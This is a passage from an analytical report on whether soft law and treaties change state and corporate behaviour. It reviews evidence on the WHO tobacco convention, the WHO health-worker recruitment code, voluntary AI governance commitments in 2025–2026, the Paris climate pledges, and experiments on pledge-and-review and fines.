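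A study's result also depends on the date from which it measures change. Studies that started from when a treaty was signed found the largest effects, those that started from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started from entry into force found none. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, because they bring officials, campaigners and journalists together around a problem. It is also possible that governments sign treaties when they have already decided to act. If a country changes its policy when it signs, a study that starts years later will count the improvement as part of the "before" period and find no effect.

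### The tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a good test of what a popular treaty can achieve without an enforcement mechanism. Governments adopted it in 2003, and by 2019 it bound 181 countries. It promotes tobacco taxes, advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free public places, and national studies show that these measures work when countries fully implement them.

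Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, collected figures from 71 countries for 1970 to 2015, covering over 95 percent of the cigarettes smoked worldwide. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they asked whether it fell faster after 2003. They first used an interrupted time series, extending the earlier trend in year-to-year changes in consumption and looking for a break. They then forecast each country's consumption after 2003 from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, assuming these factors would go on affecting smoking as they had before.

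Neither method showed a global effect. In 2008 the average adult smoked about 150 more cigarettes than the model forecast, but only a gap of at least 364 would have been statistically significant. Some regions did much better than others. The two middle columns of the table below are in cigarettes per adult, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A plus sign means that smoking fell more slowly, or rose faster, than the earlier trend implied.

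| Countries | Shift in the yearly change at 2003 | Further shift in each later year | Yearly consumption per adult against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +24 (−1 to 49) | +1.7 (−3.2 to 6.7) | No clear difference |
| High income | −23 (−67 to 22) | +0.3 (−3.7 to 4.4) | Over 1,000 fewer cigarettes |
| Low and middle income | +32 (2 to 62) | +1.5 (−5.6 to 8.5) | Over 500 more |
| Europe | −19 (−97 to 58) | −8.7 (−14.8 to −2.7) | Over 1,000 fewer |
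| Asia | +36 (11 to 61) | +1.3 (−2.8 to 5.3) | Over 500 more |
| Americas | +19 (−23 to 62) | +4.2 (0.2 to 8.2) | Little change |

Europe is the only region where both methods show a clear improvement, and the convention may not have caused it. Hoffman and colleagues note that the European Union required new members to adopt strict tobacco controls, so those countries had a strong reason to act whether or not they had joined the convention. In poorer countries, rising incomes made cigarettes easier to afford, and many governments lacked the capacity to carry out the measures they had adopted. Tobacco companies may also have shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules, in which case the convention could have increased smoking there.

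Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, reached the opposite conclusion. For smokers under 25 in 170 countries, excluding China, they compared the ten years after each country ratified with the trend over the ten years before. They estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers than that trend implied, a reduction of 15.5 percent. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the true effect could be very small. The pattern by income also differed. Low-income countries had the steepest falls, while in high-income countries the share of young people who smoked fell more slowly after ratification than before.

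Paraje and colleagues object that the earlier study, by Hoffman and colleagues, started from 2003, when only five countries had ratified, and used trends going back to 1970. The objection about dates is only partly fair, because Hoffman and colleagues also ran the analysis from the year the convention bound each country, and the result did not change. However, that analysis compared only three years on either side. Hoffman and colleagues also found no global effect when they left out China, so leaving it out does not explain the disagreement.

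The newer study's data are also a weakness, because they come from a project that uses statistical models to fill in the years without a smoking survey. This smooths the figures and can blur the sudden breaks that an interrupted time series is meant to detect. Hoffman and colleagues had used a different dataset for that reason. Paraje and colleagues got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys, which partly addresses the problem.

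*The effect of WHO FCTC ratification and the implementation of MPOWER measures* (2025), a conference paper from Paraje's university and Oxford, compared countries that ratified the convention with countries that never did. It estimates that the countries that ratified would otherwise have had 19 percent more young smokers, or about 23 million more. This method is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the comparison group is small because so few countries stayed out of the convention.

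Both findings could be right, since cigarettes per adult can hold steady while fewer young people start smoking. Both sides also agree that a lot depended on what governments did after joining. In the 23 countries where tobacco taxes rose by at least 10 percentage points as a share of the retail price, the number of young smokers fell 28 percent below the earlier trend, compared with 11.5 percent in the other countries. Paraje and colleagues note that this comparison does not isolate the effect of taxes, because governments that raised them may have been doing more to reduce smoking in general.

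The WHO tobacco convention seems to have helped governments that were willing to legislate. Tobacco researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (2015) found that ratification sped up the adoption of smoke-free laws, though the effect was already fading. Tobacco Tactics' *Lancet Commentary Reflects on 20th Anniversary of the WHO FCTC* later relayed a warning that the worldwide decline in tobacco use had stalled.

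### The WHO code on recruiting health workers

In 2010 the WHO's member states adopted a voluntary code on the international recruitment of health workers. It asks rich countries not to recruit actively from countries with critical shortages, and to help those countries train and keep their staff. Rich countries have good reason to ignore it. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* (Tam, Edge and Hoffman, 2016) cites estimates that Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States together saved $4.5 billion in education costs by recruiting doctors from sub-Saharan Africa, and that Kenya loses $500,000 for each doctor who emigrates. The countries that lose staff have little they could withhold in response.

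In 2014 Tam and colleagues sent a survey to 393 people in those four countries who recruited, regulated, studied or made policy about health workers. Forty-four replied. Eighteen of them (41 percent) were largely unaware of the code, even though they worked in areas such as workforce planning and the licensing of foreign doctors. Twenty-one knew of no changes likely to follow from it, and only four expected any. Three thought voluntary codes were an effective way to influence national policy, ten thought they were not, and most of the others called them "somewhat" effective. A survey eleven months after the code's adoption had similar results.

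These figures are rough because the response rate was only 11 percent. People who knew about the code were presumably more likely to answer, so awareness may have been even lower. Tam and colleagues asked for opinions rather than measuring migration, and they did not survey the poorer countries, where some respondents thought the code was better known. The other evidence they cite is also discouraging. In the first round of official reporting, in 2012, only 37 of 193 countries said they had taken steps to carry out the code, and nobody checked their answers. In American data from 2013, the number of doctors from sub-Saharan Africa joining the workforce was growing by 5.4 percent a year.

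Some respondents did find the code useful. It drew attention to the problem, gave campaigners something to cite, and helped British officials from different departments work together on monitoring an older national code. One Australian thought wealthy countries had made serious efforts because they did not want to be known as exploiters.

The older British code, from 2001, penalizes recruiters directly. It tells employers in the National Health Service (NHS) not to recruit actively from low-income countries, and an agency that breaks the rules can lose its right to supply the NHS, the country's largest employer. Between 2003 and 2007, the share of new doctors who had trained abroad fell from 74.7 to 45.2 percent. Tam and colleagues acknowledge that the code may not have been the main cause, since many other things affect migration. They also recommend agreements between two countries, which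 can benefit both. In 2008, for example, Canada agreed to support training and staff development in the Philippines as part of a deal on recruiting Filipino workers.

### What this means for the compliance dispute

Chayes and Chayes favoured help and persuasion, and called the effort to put sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", according to *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006). The 2022 review gives them little support, because the transparency and oversight they recommended made no measurable difference outside trade and finance. But Hoffman's team did not test financial and technical help, the other main part of their advice. Weak capacity is one likely reason for the tobacco convention's poor results in low- and middle-income countries, and a penalty would not have given those countries the officials or money they lacked.

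The review's findings fit the argument of Downs and colleagues better. If governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them, compliance will be high and measurable effects will be rare, which is roughly what researchers have found. Most of the trade treaties that worked without formal enforcement, an apparent exception, do have enforcement in Downs's broad sense because members can raise their tariffs again. Hoffman's team counted only penalties that a legal authority could impose, so their results cannot distinguish treaties that work without pressure from treaties whose members apply it informally. To settle the dispute, a study would have to record both formal and informal enforcement, as well as how much each treaty required.

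Many people in the field did not know about the recruitment code, a more basic problem that neither theory does much to explain. One Canadian respondent observed that the people who reported on the code were not the ones recruiting. Penalties or persuasion aimed at a government would change little in such a case unless it passed the rule on to hospitals and agencies, as Britain did.

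## Dialogues, codes and shared standards, with AI as the main case

Britain's health service gave its recruitment code some force by threatening to stop buying from agencies that broke it. Many non-binding texts depend on similar support. Diplomats write the text, and standards bodies, legislatures, courts and buyers, which have some power, may then build it into their own rules. Since 2019, governments have written many non-binding texts about artificial intelligence but very little binding international law.

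### How a non-binding text can change behaviour

Cooperation usually begins with agreed terms. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding AI principles, and in 2023 it revised its definition of an "AI system". Roughly, the definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use almost the same wording, so a company that knows whether its product counts as AI under one mostly knows the answer for the other.

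Agreement on a term is less useful when no one defines it. A ministerial statement by the G20 (2026) repeatedly calls for "secure and trustworthy" AI but sets no test for whether a system qualifies.

Technical bodies can turn such words into checkable requirements. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records, and an auditor can certify that it has done so. The certificate covers only the process, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. Standards also take time to write. Europe's standards bodies missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for detailed standards for the AI Act.

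Standards also depend on who takes part in writing them. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the international effort on AI evaluation, and that a group on robots and other "embodied AI" also has Chinese leadership. It argues that China has understood that standards bodies make the real rules when treaties are not an option. It also reports a complaint from the chair of a cybersecurity group at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

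A legislature can then copy the text into law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators might have passed the law anyway, but companies that had already made the promise would have found it hard to argue that compliance was impossible. This step fails if no legislature acts, or if a government treats the voluntary text as a reason to wait.

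Courts sometimes give a voluntary text more force than its drafters did. The Codex Alimentarius, a UN-backed collection of voluntary food standards, lets sellers use the name "sardines" for several species of canned fish if the label says which kind. The EU reserved the name for one species found in European waters. World Trade Organization rules tell members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so Peru, which exports a different species, challenged the EU rule there and won in 2002.

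A court can do little, though, unless someone can show a harm and trace it to whoever caused it. *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* is a transcript of a session at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Morocco's minister said that when an algorithm manipulates a child's psychology, nobody can easily measure the effect or even perceive it. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, added that when software makes a decision, it can become unclear who is responsible.

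Buyers have leverage only if they can go elsewhere. The health service could choose among many recruitment agencies. But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing power and the leading AI models are concentrated in the United States and China, and that many countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control. A small country choosing between American and Chinese models is poorly placed to insist on its own contract terms.

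### Why shared standards hold and restraint often does not

Technical standards often hold without penalties because each new user makes them more useful to the others. Suppose ten companies are considering a common format for exchanging data between their AI systems. Each company that adopts it pays 3 units and gains 1 unit for every other company that uses it.

Now suppose the same ten companies agree to hold back their new models for three months of safety tests. Customers would spend 100 on new models in that time. Any companies that release early split this money equally, and those that wait get none of it.

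| Other companies keeping the agreement | Net gain from adopting the common format | Gain from releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 3 | 25 |
| 9 | 6 | 100 |

The format is at risk only at the start. A company loses by adopting it when fewer than three others use it, so a good standard may never catch on unless a government or a large customer gets it started. Once enough companies use it, none has a reason to leave. The delay remains at risk even when every company complies, because a company gains most by breaking the promise when all its rivals keep it.

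The example exaggerates, because customers do not all switch at once and a company that skips its tests may later suffer the consequences of an accident. It also leaves out any benefit that a company gets from everyone being safer. But companies seem to think about restraint in this way. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

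Many AI proposals involve both coordination and restraint. Agreeing how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is largely a coordination problem, while agreeing not to release a model that fails the test is a restraint problem. A common test still helps with restraint because it makes a breach easier to see. The ballast tank requirement for oil tankers also made breaches easier to see, but ports could detain the ships as well.

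### The AI arrangements in late 2026

Five arrangements show how little checking and enforcement governments have agreed on so far.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners | To talk; the co-chairs publish a summary | Nobody | Nothing, because there is no commitment to break |
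| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | AI developers that volunteer | Eleven actions, such as testing models and publishing their limitations | The OECD publishes developers' own answers to a questionnaire | No formal penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 AI companies | To set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them | Mainly the companies themselves | Public criticism |
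| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 21 signatories, one of which had ratified by October 2026 | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties, once the treaty is in force | Negotiation; no fines |
| Manchester Compact (proposed in November 2026) | G20 members, if they agree | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Independent experts | Britain has named no penalty |

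The convention is the only treaty among the five, and it does not bind anyone yet. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, by the European Union in May. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so even if all four arrived in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

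The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Each party must apply the treaty's rules to public authorities, but can choose whether to apply them to private companies too or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its existing AI Act. Ratification therefore seems to have required the EU to do little that it was not already doing, which makes its commitment shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

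The OECD runs a reporting system for the Hiroshima code. Developers describe how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and anyone can read and compare the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. The OECD does not verify the reports, so they are better evidence of what developers want to be known for than of what they do. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticises a later G7 summit for hardly discussing the governance of leading models, and argues that there is a wider shift from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition.

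The newest proposal returns to safety. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under the proposal, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. That offer could matter to governments that have no laboratory of their own and must otherwise rely on what developers tell them about their models.

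The same announcement describes a domestic cyber security bill that would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that don't comply. The Compact so far has no reporting deadline or fines.

Britain will have to persuade governments that have recently taken a quite different position. In September 2026 the G20's ministers called on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, and affirmed that consumers, through free competition, would determine which AI models best meet their needs. In February the head of the US delegation at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026)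 says the British plan needs both the United States and China. The table of early releases suggests a reason for this, which is that a promise binding everyone except the strongest competitors mainly sends customers to those competitors.

### Whether companies have kept their promises

The best evidence on company promises comes from an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included outside testing of their models and protection of the files that contain them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed checklist and scored each company on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting the model files from theft, the average was 17 percent,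 and eleven companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because the researchers could count only what was public and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But outsiders cannot tell a company that quietly keeps its promise from one that ignores it, so the promise has little effect on either company's reputation. A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything, since a company that already tested its models before 2023 gets full marks for continuing to do so.

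The record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. In 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework, out of twenty that had promised one. This is a decent result for a promise without a penalty, and several of the companies had no such document before Seoul. But publishing a framework is easier than holding back a model whose risks are too high, which the companies also promised to do. Because each company sets its own risk thresholds, it largely decides for itself when that second promise applies.

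In 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

### What states agreed on in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus as a yearly meeting, alongside the new UN AI Panel. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states at the Geneva meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, far more states took part than have signed the Council of Europe's convention. The next meeting is in New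 York in May 2027.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises "four areas of emerging convergence" reported by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The first is that AI can help development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills leave many countries behind. The third is that governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone.

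The individual statements show less agreement, especially about human rights. A post on EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The post concludes that a rights-based approach divides countries.

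This may read too much into what the statements leave out. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention, whose purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. At least one member of the Group of 77, Uruguay, wanted language that the group's statement omitted. A joint statement by so many governments tends to contain only what none of them objects to. The statements do show that human rights were not a priority for everyone, which makes a common rule with real effect unlikely soon.

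According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners asked for the co-chairs' summary to include "red lines", such as bans on social scoring and on mass surveillance with biometric data like faces. None of the four areas of convergence is a ban. The EU set a much easier test in its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), which proposed judging the meeting by the clarity it brought and by participants' willingness to keep working together.

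Access to AI was the subject nearly everyone could agree on, and EJIL: Talk! describes it as the one most likely to produce real commitments. Most countries at the meeting would receive computing power, training or models, which helps explain the agreement. Acting on it is harder because the few countries that have these resources would bear much of the cost. This is the free-riding problem again, and the largest potential contributor, the United States, has so far been unenthusiastic. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, and that it also signalled doubts about voluntary compacts.

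### The case for and against soft law

The usual argument for soft law is that it is faster than a treaty, and experience with AI supports this. The G7 started its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published the code that October. The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature in September 2024, and more than two years later it had only one of the five ratifications it needed. The EU told the Geneva meeting that advanced AI was reaching capabilities unimaginable months or even weeks before, so a treaty that takes three years to negotiate and ratify may well regulate systems that are no longer in use.

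Soft law also attracts more participants, because it can include companies, which cannot join a treaty, and governments that would refuse a binding text. Nearly 170 states came to Geneva partly because attending did not commit them to anything. Wide participation is valuable for coordination problems, but it is weak evidence that the same countries would accept a burdensome rule.

Nonbinding texts are also easy to revise. The OECD was able to update its definition of AI before the EU finished its law, without asking dozens of parliaments to ratify an amendment. Companies can revise their promises just as easily, and may do so when those promises become burdensome.

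Critics first object that the wording is vague. "AI does what we want", part of the Manchester Compact's first guardrail, does not specify who "we" are or how anyone would check. At the Geneva session on human rights, the head of UN Women said that the principles were already well established but that implementation and accountability were missing. Türk's standard for human oversight is more precise, and an inspector could check most of it. In his view, oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop a system.

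A more serious worry is that voluntary agreements delay binding law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is defensible because a country that acts alone may drive companies abroad and protect few people from models built elsewhere. But the G20 works by consensus, so governments that do not want such a law could delay Britain's. Türk compared the debate to the one over climate change, where he said the world lost precious years because powerful players cast doubt on the science and put off action.

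It is hard to prove that the Compact caused the delay, because nobody knows what Britain would have done without it. California's law is evidence against this effect, since it made one of the Seoul commitments compulsory a year after they were made. The difference probably lies in the legislatures rather than the texts, because a willing legislature can copy a voluntary promise into law, while a reluctant government can use one as an excuse to wait.

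Companies also have a good deal of influence over these texts. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral joined the national leaders for a working lunch. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the executives "the sovereigns of artificial intelligence". Burnham spoke to two of them two days before he announced his plan. Governments need these conversations because the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. The risk is greater when the companies also write the rule and judge whether they have kept it, as they largely do under the Seoul commitments. Brookings recommends accepting the standards that companies offer and making them enforceable. The independent checks in the Manchester Compact would be a smaller step in that direction, if the experts could see a model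 before its release and publish their findings without the developer's permission.

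## Pledges, review and public criticism

Under the Seoul commitments, each AI company sets its own risk thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. The 2015 Paris Agreement also lets countries choose their own targets, for greenhouse gas emissions, but it adds a timetable, a duty to report and reviews by outsiders. Nearly every country joined, which makes it the biggest trial of pledge and review so far.

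### The Paris cycle

Every five years, each country must submit a national pledge (a "nationally determined contribution"). The country decides what to promise, though under the agreement each pledge should go further than the last. Every two years, it reports its emissions and its progress. Experts review the report, and other governments can then question the country about it. Every five years, all the members also take stock of whether their combined efforts are enough to meet the common goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Countries are supposed to use the results when they write their next pledges. The first stocktake ended in 2023.

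The binding duties in this cycle are mostly procedural. A country has to submit a pledge, pursue policies aimed at meeting it, and report what happened, but it does not have to succeed. A government can therefore miss its target without breaching the treaty. The agreement's compliance committee is not allowed to punish any country.

Many countries have not kept up even with the procedure. New pledges were due in early 2025, but by October 2026 only about two thirds of countries had submitted one, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Mongabay India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025) says that India and more than 100 other countries had not yet filed the standard tables that make national emissions figures comparable, which left reviewers without those figures to examine.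 Some of these countries were within their rights, because the agreement lets the poorest countries and small island states decide when to report.

Pledges are also hard to compare. Some countries promise to cut their total emissions, others to emit less per unit of economic output, and others to stay below a forecast they wrote themselves. Governments could fix this by agreeing on what a pledge must contain. They tried again in November 2026 at COP31, that year's UN climate conference in Antalya, and failed. The agenda item moves automatically to the next conference, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group.

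The conference's main political declaration collapsed too. Governments had agreed in the 2023 stocktake to move away from fossil fuels, but three years later they could not agree to repeat this. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out, and add that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on finance. When a stocktake needs consensus, governments can report a shortfall much more easily than they can assign anyone to close it.

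### Weak pledges and broken ones

A pledge can fail because a country does not keep it, or because keeping it would achieve too little. One way to tell these two problems apart is to compare the warming expected under current policies with the warming expected if every country did what it promised.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an assessment by independent analysts, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if all governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. UNEP projects 2.8°C under current policies and, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports, 2.6°C under countries' commitments. Perfect compliance would therefore lower expected warming by only 0.1 to 0.2°C and leave it more than a degree above the 1.5°C goal, so most of the shortfall comes from the pledges themselves.

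Emissions figures show the same thing. On the best path that UNEP still considers possible, warming exceeds 1.5°C and comes back down by 2100. To follow it, the world would have to emit 45 percent less in 2035 than in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent, roughly a quarter to a third of what is needed. A second UN report, described in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), puts the cut at only 6 percent. It evidently measures cuts differently, since it implies that about 60 percent is needed, but it also finds that pledges fall far short.

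Countries have also promised to reach net zero emissions, usually around the middle of the century. Climate Action Tracker expects that warming would be 1.9°C if they kept all of those promises as well. Much of the apparent ambition therefore depends on later governments keeping promises made by today's.

Most current pledges run to 2030 or 2035, so nobody can yet give a final count of broken ones, but projections suggest there will be quite a few. PBL's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025), a study by a Dutch government agency and two research institutes, covers 25 large emitters. It finds that under existing policies 15 are likely to meet their 2030 targets, but only 6 are likely to meet their 2035 targets. The outlook is worse for the G20 countries, which produce about 80 percent of global emissions. In 2025 UNEP thought that only seven members would probably meet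 their 2030 targets, according to Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*. None had strengthened its 2030 target. Carbon Pulse's *G20 emissions progress paints “sobering picture” for 2030 targets* (2026) reports that several major economies would have to cut emissions more than twice as fast as they have been.

A country on track to meet its pledge may have promised very little. Climate Action Tracker excludes from its projections any target weaker than what current policies would achieve anyway. Downs and colleagues would call such a pledge shallow, and we cannot judge from full compliance with it whether review works.

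The United States has left the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. It also says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are now rolling back climate policies on a "staggering" scale.

The Paris Agreement may still have done some good. Global emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. UNEP points out that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But cheap solar panels might have spread without any treaty, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the Paris talks had failed. Researchers have therefore tested parts of the procedure in laboratories, where they can run the same game with and without a review.

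### What review changed in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 German students play a game for real money in groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, representing cheap emission cuts, and 15 red chips worth €1 each, representing expensive ones. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group, and each chip contributed paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain to cost every player €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the risk by 2 percentage points, to zero at 100. The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing some red ones.

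In a group that has already contributed 60 chips, one more red chip costs the player who gives it €1. It brings each player €0.05 directly and lowers the risk of losing €20 by 2 percentage points, which is worth another €0.40 to each player. The player who gives the chip therefore gets back only €0.45, while the group as a whole gains €2.25, which creates the same free-riding problem as in the polluted-air example.

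The players chose a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Some groups graded after the pledges, some between the two contribution stages, and some at the end.

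In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew grading would come either before or after the contributions. Only grading at the end noticeably raised contributions, which were 19 percent higher than in groups without grading, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent. Under the game's rules, those risks correspond to contributions of 58 and 69 chips.

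That would be a useful improvement if it is real, but the evidence is weak. There were only about ten groups of each kind, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11 percent of the time (p = .112). Researchers normally want that figure to be below 5 percent. The grades came after the game was over, so any effect must have come from players expecting to be judged.

The experiment also suggests how review might work. Review led players to propose higher targets but did not directly increase contributions. Higher targets were associated with higher pledges, and players who saw high pledges expected the others to give more. Each extra chip that a player expected from the others was associated with 0.77 more chips in the player's own contribution, compared with 0.31 for each extra chip in the player's own pledge. Players seem to have given more because they thought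 others would, and review may help mainly by making that belief reasonable.

The belief is easily destroyed. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total. Despite bad grades, the 6 groups that made catastrophe certain averaged 1.66 each, and their more cooperative members cut back once they saw what was happening.

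Players also graded themselves more kindly than others did. When grading came at the end, the average grade from others was 3.6 and the average self-assessment was 2.4, where lower is better. Players gave good grades for big promises when they graded before anyone had contributed, but at the end they marked down people who had promised a lot and given little. If reviewers assess only new pledges, governments can therefore earn good reviews by promising a lot, whether or not they deliver.

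Real negotiations are harder in most respects. The students could see exactly what everyone gave, and they all pledged in the same unit. There were also only five of them, and free riding generally gets worse in larger groups.

### Fines on self-chosen targets

If grades are too weak, a fine might seem the obvious remedy. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested this with 371 participants in Singapore, who played in groups of three. In each round, every player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. A player earned 12 points per unit unless a disaster struck, in which case the player earned nothing that round. The risk of disaster was

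(total production / 100)².

If all three players produce 19.2 units each, the risk is 33 percent and each can expect about 154 points, which is the best they can do together. But each player can gain by producing a little more, because that player keeps the extra income while all three share the extra risk. Players who care only about their own earnings end up producing 25.8 units each, with a 60 percent risk, and can expect about 124 points.

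The first three rounds had no agreement, to show what each player would do without one. After that, some groups could make pledges for three rounds at a time. Players proposed their own limits, voted on whether to accept the whole set, and then decided individually whether to join, much as countries ratify a treaty. In some groups, members paid a fine of 8 points for each unit above their own pledge. In some groups, players also moved reputation points between their two partners after each round, and the player who finished with the most had a tree planted in their name.

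| Version of the game | Average production | Joined the agreement | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

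None of the agreements reduced production. Most players joined, and they kept at least nine in ten of their pledges, but the average pledge was between 25 and 26 units, which is more than people produced with no agreement. Anyone looking only at the last column would think the agreements were very successful. This is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described.

The fine would have been large enough to work if everyone had joined and pledged the best amount for the group. However, players could avoid it by staying out or making an easy pledge, and many did. The penalty in the polluted-air example worked because it applied to any country that failed to cut, whereas here each player chose what the penalty applied to.

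Peer evaluation may have weakened pledges. In groups without fines, 16 percent of pledges were ambitious with peer evaluation and 33 percent without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Players gave fewer points to heavy producers but no extra points for ambitious pledges. Players who lost points did not produce less afterwards.

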